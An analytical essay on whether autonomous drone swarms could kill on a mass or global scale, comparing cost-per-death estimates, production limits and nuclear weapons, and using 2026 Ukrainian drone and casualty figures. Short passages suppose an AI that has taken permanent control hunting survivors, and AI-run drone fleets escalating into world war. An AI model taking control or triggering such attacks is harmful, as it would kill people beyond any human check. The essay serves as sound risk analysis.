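Russell and his co-authors had called autonomous weapons "potentially scalable weapons of mass destruction". Kallenborn took up that claim in his 2020 study for a US Air Force research centre. To work out what separates weapons of mass destruction from ordinary ones, he looked at how much harm they do, whether their users can spare civilians, and whether they kill in an unusual way, such as by disease or radiation.

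Drones kill by ordinary means, with explosives or guns. He argues that they can still do harm on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction, because an attacker can always add more. Whether they can spare civilians depends on who chooses the targets. If people do, a swarm is morally no different from any other long-range weapon, so he applies the label only to armed, fully autonomous swarms.

The argument about harm would also apply to ordinary bombers, which are not classed as weapons of mass destruction. Kallenborn writes that 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles would meet virtually any threshold for mass casualties, but so would 10,000 crewed aircraft with the same load. The important difference, as Russell pointed out, is that autonomy lets very few people launch very many weapons.

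In an article for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn argues that swarms are easy to enlarge, citing the chip maker Intel, which flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. But he notes in his study that the drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics followed a program and did not communicate with one another, so they were not a true swarm. A light show also takes place over a site the organisers control, while an attacker has to get the drones to people who will hide from them.

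His argument about civilians rests on how hard it is for software to judge who is a lawful target. An autonomous drone has to tell a rifle from a rake, a soldier from a farmer who owns a rifle, and a fit soldier from one too sick or badly wounded to be a lawful target. In a swarm, one drone's mistake can spread to the rest, such as when it reports a convoy of civilian vehicles as military. The roboticist Noel Sharkey expected in 2012 that machines might be able to distinguish lawful targets in narrow circumstances within 50 years. Ronald Arkin, another roboticist, thinks they could eventually do better than soldiers, because they feel no fear or anger and can take the risk of holding their fire.

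If Arkin is right, the label would no longer apply once the software improved enough, even though the swarm could kill just as many people. Scharre had already objected that the film's drones are fairly discriminate, since they hunt particular individuals. Kallenborn can answer that recognising a face is easier than judging whether someone is a lawful target. But a government that wanted to murder a minority would not care about telling soldiers from civilians, and Kallenborn warns that software could select people by visible ethnic traits. Better recognition would then make the weapon more dangerous, so his second criterion is poorly suited to the use that should worry people most.

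### How large the harm could be

In his essay *In Defense of 'WMD'*, Kallenborn judges that swarms are unlikely to match a thermonuclear weapon such as the Tsar Bomba, the largest bomb ever tested. He places them alongside chemical weapons, some biological weapons and potentially low-yield nuclear weapons. The bombs the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki were small by later standards, so this puts the rough upper limit at around the toll of those two attacks. His study gives 90,000 to 146,000 deaths for Hiroshima, including some 20,000 soldiers, and 39,000 to 80,000 for Nagasaki.

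Reaching that limit would take an enormous swarm. The largest he mentions in the essay has 100,000 drones. If each killed at most one person, the swarm would match Hiroshima only if nearly every drone killed someone. The study also describes hundreds of thousands of drones sent against a city or a base, which would allow for losses. If three quarters failed to arrive and the rest each killed one person, the Hiroshima toll would take 360,000 to 584,000 drones. Larger warheads would lower the number, but they would need larger and more expensive aircraft.

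### Objections to the label

The term "weapons of mass destruction" was disputed before anyone applied it to drones. The defence scholar Seth Carus found 20 definitions within the US government alone. Some list types of weapon, usually nuclear, biological and chemical, and give no basis for adding new ones. Others define the term by effect and would include the airliners that hijackers flew into buildings on 11 September 2001. In 1946 the United Nations tried to combine the two approaches by adding future weapons "comparable in destructive effect" to those on its list. Kallenborn objects that the list includes poisons that assassins have used to kill individuals, so a handgun would also count as comparable.

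Some scholars would drop the term "weapon of mass destruction" because, they argue, it lumps together weapons with very different effects and helps politicians justify wars, as in Iraq in 2003. Kallenborn replies with a 2012 opinion poll on Syria, in which 17% of Americans supported military involvement, but 63% did if the government used chemical weapons on its people. The pollsters asked specifically about chemical weapons, so he concludes that the public does not need the broader term to change its mind. This is a fair defence of the term, but it weakens the case for applying it to drones, because people were reacting to a long-standing horror of poison gas and drones do not provoke anything similar.

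The number of possible defences is another difficulty. People cannot do much against a nuclear explosion, and few civilians own protection against nerve agents, but one inventory that Kallenborn cites lists 537 systems on the market for countering aerial drones. He acknowledges that nobody knows how well many of them work against a swarm, but he still thinks that defences make swarms a less reliable deterrent than nuclear weapons, which weakens the case for classing them as weapons of mass destruction.

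The label would also be hard to apply. Full autonomy exists mainly in software, so an inspector might not be able to tell which of two identical drones counted. Kallenborn suggests a provisional threshold of 1,000 drones, each with about as much explosive as a hand grenade, but admits that a state could build 999 to stay under it. He still considers the effort worthwhile, because two treaties ban weapons of mass destruction from the seabed and from space without defining them, and would cover autonomous swarms if they were classed as such weapons. That would be a legal benefit, but neither treaty affects drones that fly over cities.

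### Why a city-scale weapon is not a global one

A weapon can deserve to be classed as a weapon of mass destruction and still fall far short of causing a global catastrophe. By Kallenborn's figures, chemical weapons caused more than 1.3 million casualties in the First World War, including about 90,000 deaths. Every list of weapons of mass destruction includes them, yet four years of use by the great powers killed fewer than a tenth of the million people required for the lowest level of harm. At four drones per death, the 1,000 drones Kallenborn sets as the threshold for classing a swarm as a weapon of mass destruction would kill 250 people.

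A million deaths would take 7 to 11 attacks as deadly as Hiroshima, 10 million would take 68 to 111, and half of humanity would take 28,000 to 46,000. The world has only about 550 cities of a million or more people, so killing 146,000 people in each would kill about 80 million, or 1% of humanity. To kill more, an attacker would have to kill a larger share of each city or attack smaller towns, where the same number of drones would reach fewer people.

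For the same reason, multiplying the film's price of 50 dollars per death does not give a reliable cost for killing half of humanity. The total would be about 208 billion dollars, which a superpower could afford, but the price depends on crowded streets and people who have had no warning. After the first attack, other cities would be on their guard. To surprise them all, an attacker would have to strike every city at once, with hundreds of thousands of drones already near each one.

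Ten such attacks at once, spread over several regions, would count as a global catastrophe under the definition Maas and colleagues use. Only a state could plausibly prepare them in the near term, since Kallenborn expects sophisticated swarms to remain limited to advanced militaries for some time. The attacking state would be at war with every country it had hit, and if some of those countries had nuclear weapons, the drones might cause only a small share of the deaths.

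## The Cambridge assessment of whether swarms could kill a million people

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke set the threshold for a global catastrophe at a million deaths and considered whether drone swarms could reach it. They posted a draft of their chapter in June 2022, when they were at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and published the final version in August 2023 in the book *The Era of Global Risk*.

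The Cambridge assessment concludes that autonomous weapons are unlikely to kill a million people by themselves in the near term, and suggests that limits on production could last a decade or more. It argues that swarms are no cheaper than the weapons of mass destruction that states already have, and that industry makes too few drones that could kill at a useful distance. Its drone figures date from 2019 to 2021, before the war in Ukraine led to mass production of small attack drones, so the argument about production needs the most revision.

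### A price of 400 dollars per death

For the price of a swarm they rely on Aguirre's 2020 post, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. Aguirre supposes that mass production could bring the cost of a small autonomous drone down to 100 dollars. If half the drones succeed, each death takes two drones, or 200 dollars. He doubles this to pay for delivery, which makes 400 dollars per death and 40 million dollars for 100,000 deaths. (Maas and colleagues write "casualties", which would normally include the wounded, but Aguirre was counting people killed.)

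The table scales his estimate linearly. The last column doubles the cost to cover delivery, as he does, but uses the wartime figures of 500 dollars per drone and a 75% loss rate, which gives 4,000 dollars per death.

| Deaths | Drones at 2 per death | Cost at $400 per death | Cost at $4,000 per death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | $40 million | $400 million |
| 1 million | 2 million | $400 million | $4 billion |
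| 10 million | 20 million | $4 billion | $40 billion |
| Half of humanity | 8.3 billion | $1.7 trillion | $17 trillion |
| Everyone | 16.6 billion | $3.3 trillion | $33 trillion |

If the table's figures are right, cost would do little to prevent the two lower levels of harm. Killing ten million people at wartime prices would cost 40 billion dollars, about a fifteenth of what the United States spent on its armed forces in 2018.

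### Why the cost per death would rise

Aguirre's success rate of one half applies to a surprise attack on a crowded place. Ten million deaths would take a hundred attacks of the size he costed, and extrapolating linearly means assuming that every attack would succeed at the same rate as the first. A critic replying to his post argued that even a single attack would soon lose its surprise. Drones moving at about 20 kilometres an hour would need half an hour to reach people 10 kilometres away, and by then the noise and people's phones would have spread the alarm. The critic also expected people and towns to protect themselves once they knew such attacks were a danger.

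Aguirre called this analysis speculative. He thought it assumed that attackers would improve little while defenders would pay to protect every vulnerable place, and he pointed out that the defences would be a heavy burden. The critic answered that anyone who imagines better drones should imagine better defences too. Neither had data, but the estimate depends heavily on the point they dispute. If warning cut the success rate from a half to a twentieth, each death would cost 4,000 dollars even with 100-dollar drones, and ten million deaths would cost 40 billion. A rich state could still pay that, so the larger difficulty at this scale is getting 200 million drones near their victims.

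Doubling the cost to cover delivery allows 100 dollars to move each drone, whether the victim lives in the nearest city or on a Pacific island. That may be more than enough for the city, but it is far too little for the island.

People also become harder to find as fewer of them remain. Suppose that drones search at random, and that the cost of each death rises in inverse proportion to the share of people still alive. Once half of humanity is dead, the next death costs 800 dollars instead of 400. Adding up the cost of every death gives:

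cost = c × N × ln(1 / (1 − f))

Here c is the cost of the first death, N is the population at the start and f is the share killed. For ten million deaths, the result almost exactly matches the straight-line estimate. Killing half of humanity would cost 2.3 trillion dollars instead of 1.7 trillion, and killing 99% would cost about 15 trillion. Reducing humanity to 5,000 survivors, the extinction threshold in the forecasting exercise that Karger described, would cost about 48 trillion, more than 14 times the straight-line estimate and nearly half of the world's yearly output. The model still favors the attacker, because it assumes that nobody hides, flees or shoots back.

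### Whether industry could make enough drones

Maas and colleagues put more weight on supply. They cite a 2019 estimate by Janes, a defence information company, that buyers worldwide would order more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. At Aguirre's rate of two drones per death, 2,000 attack drones would kill 1,000 people. The consumer market was much larger. About 5 million drones were sold in 2020, and sales were forecast to reach 9.6 million in 2030. They concluded that attacks on the scale of a global catastrophe might become possible if the whole commercial industry switched to making weapons, but that obtaining enough drones would be hard, given how small the military market was.

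Drone production has since exceeded what this argument assumed. Ukraine alone now builds millions of small attack drones a year, so it makes more of them in a day than Janes expected the whole world to buy in ten years. Janes was presumably counting larger aircraft built to return from their missions, and its forecast may not have been wrong about those. But it was a poor guide to how many armed drones factories could make, because the drones that came to matter were cheap, expendable and largely assembled from commercial parts.

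The chapter acknowledged that a war between well-matched powers could lead governments to buy far more drones than they had bought for fighting insurgents, and noted that the US Navy was already discussing "super swarms" of up to a million in 2020. It gave less weight to two other ways around the shortage of drones. Larger drones could each kill dozens of people, but the supply of explosives would then become the limit. Billions of insect-sized drones might be possible one day, but they would probably lack the power, range and payload to do much more than reconnaissance.

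The supply argument now rests on stocks and delivery. Ukraine uses up its drones at the front, whereas a surprise attack would need millions in storage. At Aguirre's rate, a million deaths would take two million drones, which a single country can now produce in a year. At 100 drones per death, they would take 100 million, still far more than a single country's yearly output. Most small drones now in production can fly only a few tens of kilometres, and the chapter's definition requires deaths in several regions of the world. Maas and colleagues write that their calculations do "not even begin to address questions of delivery", and higher output has done little to resolve those questions.

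### What nuclear weapons already offer

A government that wanted to kill millions of people would compare drones with other weapons. Aguirre estimates that a nuclear warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and concludes that enough drones to kill 100,000 people would be just as cost-effective. Maas and colleagues cite lower prices. An American B61 bomb costs about 4.9 million dollars, a Minuteman III missile with three warheads about 48.5 million, and a North Korean warhead between 18 and 53 million.

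Aguirre also cites an estimate that a 100-kiloton explosion over downtown San Francisco would kill 200,000 people. If each American warhead killed that many, the B61 would cost about 25 dollars per death and the Minuteman about 81, compared with 400 for his drones. If each North Korean warhead killed 100,000, the cost would be 180 to 530 dollars per death, about the same as the drones. These figures understate the cost per death of nuclear weapons, since few targets are as crowded as central San Francisco and the figures leave out research, silos and submarines. They also understate it for drones, because a wartime drone costs five times what Aguirre assumed. Maas and colleagues judge swarms less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, "although not dramatically so". That seems right if the 100-dollar drone ever exists, but otherwise too generous to drones.

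Nuclear weapons can also kill on a scale that no drone force approaches. According to the chapter, American planners in 1955 expected their war plan to kill 60 million people in the Soviet Union and injure another 17 million. The 1962 plan would have killed about 285 million in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the time, later recalled projections of up to 600 million deaths once fallout on neutral and allied countries was included. At two drones per death, killing 600 million people would take 1.2 billion drones, or 240 times the number sold to consumers in 2020.

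Governments have prepared for decades to kill on the scale of a drone catastrophe, so one cannot be ruled out by assuming that no government would do so. A better argument against it is that those governments already have nuclear weapons for that purpose. Since Kallenborn's upper bound for deaths from a swarm is roughly the toll of Hiroshima or Nagasaki, Maas and colleagues expect armies to see swarms as an addition to their nuclear forces rather than a replacement.

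### Whether even nuclear war could kill everyone

If a nuclear war would not cause human extinction, a drone war almost certainly would not either. Recent work leans towards humanity surviving a nuclear war but leaves considerable uncertainty. Vermeer's team reached its conclusion for a launch of all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. A commenter on the essay *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* put the chance that nuclear weapons alone will directly cause extinction by 2100 at well below 0.1%, but thought they could contribute to it in a war that also involved biological weapons and hostile AI.

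Most of the argument is about food. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* describes a decade too cold for farming, in which most people starve, and calls it debatable whether anyone would survive. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a more recent review, finds nothing in physics or present technology that would stop humanity from growing enough food, for example by using greenhouses, farming seaweed or moving crops. Trade and distribution would be harder problems.

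The climate science is also unsettled. Rutgers' *Willful Ignorance of the Global Impact of Nuclear War*, which summarises an article by the climate scientists Alan Robock and Lili Xia, acknowledges large uncertainties about how fires would spread in modern cities and how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. According to the Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, an expert committee also found it extremely hard to predict the consequences of any particular war with much confidence. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* reports simulations in which even a small regional nuclear war disturbs the climate and spreads fallout far beyond the war zone for years.

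Maas and colleagues cite analyses that, like Vermeer's, expect humanity to survive the loss of 99.99% of people. They also cite the reply that a collapse on that scale could lead to extinction later, or to a much poorer recovery. A drone war would not produce the smoke of a nuclear war, so any slow extinction after it would have to come from social collapse.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that Vermeer overlooks time. An AI that had permanently taken control could pursue any plan for as long as it needed. The objection also applies to the search for scattered survivors, which becomes feasible if nobody can ever stop it. But such an AI would already have won, and drones would be only one of many tools available to it.

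### Easier access

The argument that states have better weapons applies mainly to the nine that have nuclear ones. Maas and colleagues concede that swarms could compete with other weapons of mass destruction because making them requires no fissile material or toxins, which governments control worldwide. Aguirre adds that a swarm would be far cheaper to develop and, unlike a nuclear weapon, would probably become much more effective as technology improved. He notes that fewer than 20 years passed between the first nuclear test in 1945 and the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 2020 he guessed that a major military could develop such a swarm within a few years. No state appears to have done so yet, but the war in Ukraine has produced much of the industry and experience a state would need.

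*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) identifies the maturing of AI-coordinated swarms in Ukraine as the most concrete way smaller actors could become able to do much greater damage. The danger comes from combining the technology with knowledge tested in battle, and that knowledge is spreading. The paper cites a report that drug cartel members had slipped into Ukraine to learn to fly drones.

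Getting some drones is much easier than getting millions of them. Maas and colleagues doubt that any non-state group could expand its attacks to a global scale or prepare them unnoticed, and Aguirre's critic thought that producing even hundreds of thousands of autonomous drones would be too large an industrial undertaking for such a group. Aguirre largely agreed, and saw a greater risk in smaller states that make or buy such weapons and companies that export them. A middle-sized state without nuclear weapons is therefore the most plausible buyer of a drone force meant for mass killing, but it would also have the most to fear from retaliation by a nuclear-armed enemy.

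### Control over who dies

Aguirre argues that a swarm, unlike a nuclear strike, would leave buildings and farmland largely intact, so its owner could occupy the territory soon afterwards. It could also spare children and the wounded, or attack only soldiers. He thinks these advantages would make leaders more willing to use it, because they would feel less guilt about killing people they had marked as enemies.

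His critic replied that history doesn't support this, since governments go to war over national interests and moral scruples count for much less. Aguirre answered that precision was not his main reason. Autonomous weapons are harder to trace and put none of the user's own soldiers at risk, and he thought the American drone strikes of recent decades showed how much avoiding that risk matters. The critic then saw a tension in the argument, because an untraceable attack is also less likely to provoke immediate retaliation.

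Both may be right about different kinds of attack. Low risk to the attacker and doubt about who launched the drones make small strikes more tempting, and those kill dozens or hundreds of people. These factors would matter much less in an attack that killed a million, because investigators could study the wreckage of millions of drones and only a few states could have built that many.

### Genocide and repression

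Maas and colleagues leave some cases open, including drones that carry other weapons of mass destruction and the use of drones for genocide or mass repression. In genocide or repression, several obstacles to a foreign attack disappear. The government already controls the territory, its victims have no air defences, and the killing can go on for months. A high share of the drones could reach people, and a city under siege could not count on help from its own army.

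Governments have been able to kill on this scale without drones. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed largely with machetes, clubs and guns murdered an estimated 800,000 people in about a hundred days. But the organisers needed very large numbers of people to take part, and some refused. Autonomous weapons would remove this need, which is Aguirre's main reason for classing some of them as weapons of mass destruction. He also worries that a weapon built to follow every order removes the check provided by soldiers who disobey. A reader of his post feared that one of the most troubling effects of autonomous weapons could be that they might let autocratic governments survive without popular support.

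This is probably the most plausible way for drones to kill a million people, since it needs neither long range nor a surprise attack on several continents. However, it would not meet the chapter's definition of a global catastrophe if all the deaths were in one country.

### A war that nobody chose

Motive matters less if the killing starts automatically. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which states guard their borders with many millions of drones and gradually hand control of them to AI. To appear tough in negotiations, leaders program the fleets to attack if the other side crosses certain lines. One such attack sets off others, and the resulting world war kills almost everyone.

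The first half of this scenario is easier to believe than the second. Its fleets number in the tens of millions. At two drones per death, 50 million drones would kill 25 million people, or 0.3% of humanity, even if they all attacked civilians instead of each other. Nearly all the deaths would therefore have to come from other weapons or from the collapse that followed.

For this reason Maas and colleagues consider the combination of AI and nuclear weapons much more dangerous than swarms. *AI in military decision-making* (Garcia, 2025) also names the use of AI in nuclear command and control as the most serious long-term risk. Even unarmed uncrewed vehicles could add to the nuclear danger. In the chapter's example, cheap autonomous vessels that tracked nuclear-armed submarines might persuade one side that it could destroy the other's forces in a first strike. Even if the machines were only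 watching a rival's nuclear forces from close by, the rival might think a first strike was being prepared. Few governments seem interested in letting AI launch nuclear weapons, and senior American defence officials have promised to keep a person in the decision, but that person would have to judge what the machines were doing, perhaps within minutes.

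## Ukraine's front line in 2026: drones built for each casualty

Turchin, Aguirre and Aguirre's critic all had to guess how many drones it takes to kill one person, because no army had used enough of them to find out. Ukraine now has, and its defence ministry publishes monthly counts of the Russian soldiers that Ukrainian drones kill or wound. Dividing the number of drones built by that count gives the largest available measurement of how effective small drones are. Both numbers need checking first, because production totals mix different kinds of aircraft and the casualty count comes from one side in the war.

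### Drone production

In 2022 seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. The Centre calls this a 900 per cent rise, but it is a 900-fold increase. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky put output at 10 million drones a year and set a target of 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*).

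In November, Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, gave a lower estimate in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026). He expects Ukraine to make 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026, not counting bombers, fixed-wing drones or interceptors. The two figures are compatible if the other types add 1 or 2 million. Firsov does not speak for the ministry, but his estimate is close to the capacity of more than 8 million FPV drones a year that Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council claimed early in 2026.

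Russian figures vary more. *Rémületes hírt közölt Oroszország* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság, quotes Denis Manturov, Russia's first deputy prime minister, as saying in June that manufacturers could make more than 15,000 FPV drones a day, a number that took them a month to make in 2023. That rate would yield about 5.5 million a year. Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia plans to build 7.3 million in 2026, or 20,000 a day, according to 24 Kanal's *Росія планує виробити понад 7 мільйонів FPV-дронів у 2026 році* (2026). These figures are for capacity and planned production, so neither is a count of drones built.

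| Who gave the figure | Amount | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zelensky, July 2026 | 10 million a year | Ukrainian drones, apparently of all kinds |
| Firsov, November 2026 | 8–9 million in 2026 | Ukrainian FPV drones |
| Ukraine's security council, early 2026 | over 8 million a year | Ukrainian capacity for FPV drones |
| Manturov, June 2026 | about 5.5 million a year | Russian capacity for FPV drones |
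| Ukrainian intelligence, May 2026 | 7.3 million in 2026 | FPV drones Russia plans to build |
| Ukrainian intelligence, October 2026 | over 100,000 in 2026 | Long-range drones Russia has ordered |

The last row comes from *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026). Russia orders far fewer long-range drones than FPVs, and adding them would raise the FPV total by less than 2%.

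*Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the ministry's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones by October as it had a year earlier, while deliveries had grown almost 3.7-fold. Those figures cover what one agency ordered and received, not how many drones Ukraine produced. FPV output only about doubled, so some of the increase probably came from the agency buying drones that army units or charities would once have bought themselves. *Ukraine plans to double drone supplies, triple deep strikes* (Livingstone, 2026) reported in November on a plan that may likewise reflect increased spending more than increased factory output.

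Russia and Ukraine together make roughly 15 to 17 million drones a year, about twice Statista's estimate of 8.2 million for the world's non-military market in 2024. No other country is known to build armed drones in comparable numbers. China's own military drone output is not public, but it is mainly a supplier in this war. Forsal.pl's *7 milionów dronów. Rosja przygotowuje się do potężnej ofensywy* (2026) describes Chinese companies selling Russia motors, batteries, optics and electronics, partly through front companies. China's government denies supplying technology for military use. China also dominates the market for the raw materials, according to The National (2025), so either side's output could fall sharply if China restricted exports.

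Western orders are much smaller than Ukraine's output. UA.NEWS's *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) mentions a Pentagon order for 1,320 FPV drones from a Ukrainian company, which is about an hour and a half of Ukraine's production. Britain had received 6,000 FPV drones in 2025 when The National reported that Ukraine was using an average of 9,000 drones of all kinds a day.

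### The count of 302,000

Ukraine's defence ministry announced on 27 October 2026 that its forces had used drones to kill or severely wound 302,000 Russian soldiers since January. According to the Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026), the ministry bases the figure on video of the strikes. Units record each strike in Delta, the army's battlefield information system, and Brave1, a government body for defence technology, checks the recordings. Units earn points for confirmed strikes and can exchange them for more drones and other equipment.

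This is a better system for counting enemy losses than most armies have had. Units have a reason to film and submit every hit, so the count probably misses few that cameras could see. They also have a reason to claim as much as they can. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* lists 40 points for a destroyed tank, 50 for a rocket artillery system and 120 for a Russian soldier captured alive by a drone. Brave1 can reject a weak claim, but it belongs to the same government that benefits from a high total.

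Video can show that a drone reached a soldier without showing how badly he was hurt or whether he died later. If two drones hit the same soldier, a checker has to notice this to avoid counting him twice. Italpress' *Le forze ucraine hanno colpito con droni oltre 2 milioni di obiettivi* (2026) notes that the estimate has not been independently confirmed, and that a confirmed hit does not always mean a lasting loss.

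The ministry's figures disagree slightly. *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, first put Russian losses to drones in May at 31,530. The later month-by-month list in *302,000 Russian troops have been killed or wounded by Defense Forces drones* (2026) gives 30,548. For April, the minister at the time, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced 35,203, as reported in The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026), but the later list gives 33,961. Both later figures are 3 or 4% lower. Checkers may have removed some claims after the first announcement, which would be mildly reassuring, or the two counts may follow different rules.

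Ukraine's General Staff counted 46,230 Russians killed or irrecoverably wounded in September, 32,739 of them (71%) by drones. For 2026 up to mid-November, it claims more than 420,000 Russian losses from all causes, according to OBOZ.UA's *Цифра вражає* (2026), compared with more than 320,000 from drones, or about 76%. Both totals come from Ukraine, so comparing them can reveal an inconsistency but cannot confirm either number.

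Other published shares range from 60% to more than 90%, mostly because they measure different things. The headline of UNN's *Unmanned systems account for up to 60% of enemy casualties* refers to casualties, but the figure, which commander-in-chief Oleksandr Syrskyi gave in late 2025, covers targets of every kind. The ministry's figure of more than 90%, from June 2026, also covers all targets.

### Five hits in six were on something other than a soldier

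Soldiers are a minority of what Ukrainian drones hit, and a shrinking one. UA.NEWS's *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck* (2026) gives the ministry's monthly totals for all verified hits. Next to the monthly casualties they look like this:

| Month of 2026 | All verified hits | Soldiers killed or seriously wounded | Soldiers as a share of hits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
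| January | 105,800 | 29,572 | 28% |
| February | 105,300 | 26,204 | 25% |
| March | 157,200 | 33,989 | 22% |
| April | 160,730 | 33,961 | 21% |
| May | 181,128 | 30,548 | 17% |
| June | 200,220 | 27,072 | 14% |
| July | 226,370 | 30,272 | 13% |
| August | 252,460 | 29,554 | 12% |
| September | 255,930 | 32,739 | 13% |

Verified hits grew 2.4-fold between January and September, but casualties barely changed. The extra drones hit vehicles, equipment and, above all, other drones. By 11 August the ministry had verified more than 260,000 engagements against Russian drones, compared with roughly 222,000 soldiers counted as casualties, according to the UK Defence Journal (2026).

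The flat casualty figures suggest that the supply of drones was no longer what limited casualties. Firsov says that Russian assault groups have shrunk from 30 to 50 men at the start of the war to between two and four now, because drones can catch almost anyone who moves. A drone that reaches such a small group will seldom hit more than one or two people, and sending fewer men forward at a time gives the other side fewer targets.

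### Drones built for each casualty

Firsov's estimate covers the whole of 2026, while the ministry's count stops on 25 October, the 298th day of the year. At a steady rate of production, Ukraine would have built 6.5 to 7.3 million FPV drones by that day:

8 million × 298/365 ≈ 6.5 million

9 million × 298/365 ≈ 7.3 million

Dividing both by 302,000 gives about 22 to 24 FPV drones built for each Russian soldier killed or seriously wounded. The true figure is somewhat lower if output grew during the year, because Ukraine would then have built fewer drones by October.

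Other reasonable production figures give different ratios. Zelensky's rate of 10 million drones of all kinds a year gives 27 drones per casualty. Forsal.pl reports a Ukrainian plan from the start of the year for just over 7 million drones of all types, and the ratio would be 19 if factories had only met that plan. Russian output should be left out because Ukraine publishes no comparable count of its own soldiers hit by Russian drones.

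A similar ratio for 2025 is about 19 FPV drones built for each verified hit on a soldier. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence recorded 819,737 verified hits that year, nearly 240,000 of them on soldiers, and factories made 4.5 million FPV drones. In 2026, casualties per day rose by about 54% while FPV production rose by 78 to 100%. The additional drones therefore caused fewer casualties each than those of 2025, but better Russian defences and a change in how Ukraine uses its drones could explain this as easily as a shortage of targets.

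### Drones built and drones flown

Many of these drones never took part in an attack. Ukrainian crews flew almost 357,000 missions in April 2026, including reconnaissance, according to 24 Kanal. Factories making 8 to 9 million FPV drones a year produce an average of 670,000 to 750,000 a month, about twice the number of recorded missions. April's output may have been below average, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many drones were in storage, in transit or in training units, or did not work.

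Counting flights therefore gives a lower ratio. The 357,000 missions in April produced 33,961 casualties, or 10.5 flights for each. The Unmanned Systems Forces, the Ukrainian military's separate drone branch, flew 435,700 strike missions from September to November and hit 188,145 targets, according to UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026). They claim 50,289 Russians killed or wounded, or 8.7 strike missions for each.

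| What is counted | Drones or flights | Casualties | For each casualty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FPV drones built, 2025 | 4.5 million | 240,000 | 19 |
| FPV drones built, 1 January to 25 October 2026 | 6.5–7.3 million | 302,000 | 22–24 |
| All missions, April 2026 | 357,000 | 33,961 | 10.5 |
| Strike missions of the Unmanned Systems Forces, autumn 2026 | 435,700 | 50,289 | 8.7 |

The specialists are not typical. According to the headline of Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем*, they make up 2.5% of the armed forces but account for 35% of all hits. In September they claimed 13,468 of the 32,739 casualties that the ministry attributed to drones, or 41%. They also fly reusable bombers, so 8.7 strike missions may have used up fewer than 8.7 drones.

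### Independent hit rates

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept his own statistics while serving as a volunteer on a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in 2024 and 2025. He reports in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) that 43% of his team's sorties hit the intended target. Including the missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or interference, the rate was between 20 and 30%. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them from taking off.

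Jajcay's figures cover one team on one part of the front, but they are consistent with other estimates. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) cites Ukrainian sources for an effectiveness of 20 to 50%, with large differences between units, and adds that crews often have to launch several drones at one target. The Unmanned Systems Forces' 188,145 hits in 435,700 strike missions also come to 43%. The exact match with Jajcay's rate is a coincidence, since the Unmanned Systems Forces fly other types of drone too, but a rate between 20 and 50% looks reasonable.

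These rates offer a partial test of the ministry's numbers. If 20 to 50% of launched drones hit something and a quarter never take off, each hit requires building 2.7 to 6.7 drones. By 25 October the ministry had verified about 1.85 million hits, or one for every 3.5 to 4 FPV drones built. Drones other than FPVs made some of those hits, especially those on Russian drones. Hits on drones made up about a fifth of the total up to August, and excluding them raises the figure to 4.5 to 5. Both results lie inside the expected range, so the official count is possible, but the test can't rule out considerable exaggeration. If the true number of hits were a third lower, each would have taken 6.7 to 7.5 drones, which is still around the top of the range.

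### Why the commander's price is so low

Robert Brovdi, commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces, says his units spent an average of 1,050 dollars for each Russian soldier they killed or wounded in the autumn of 2026. LB.ua's *Сили безпілотних систем з вересня уразили майже 188 тисяч цілей* (2026) gives monthly averages that fell from 1,212 dollars in September to 859 in November. Jajcay puts the cost of an FPV sortie at about 500 dollars. At that price, the 22 to 24 drones built for each casualty would cost 11,000 to 12,000 dollars, more than ten times Brovdi's average.

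Brovdi is most likely counting only the drones his crews used against soldiers. At a hit rate of 43%, hitting one person takes about 2.3 launches, which at 500 dollars each cost about 1,160 dollars, close to his average. If so, an expert crew with soldiers in view needs two or three drones for each casualty, and the remaining twenty or so went to other targets, failed, or have not been used yet.

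A planner estimating how many drones a country must build to fight this kind of war should use 22 to 24. For an attack meant only to kill people, the relevant number lies somewhere between that and Brovdi's two or three, and would depend mostly on how well the attacker could find and reach people.

### From casualties to deaths

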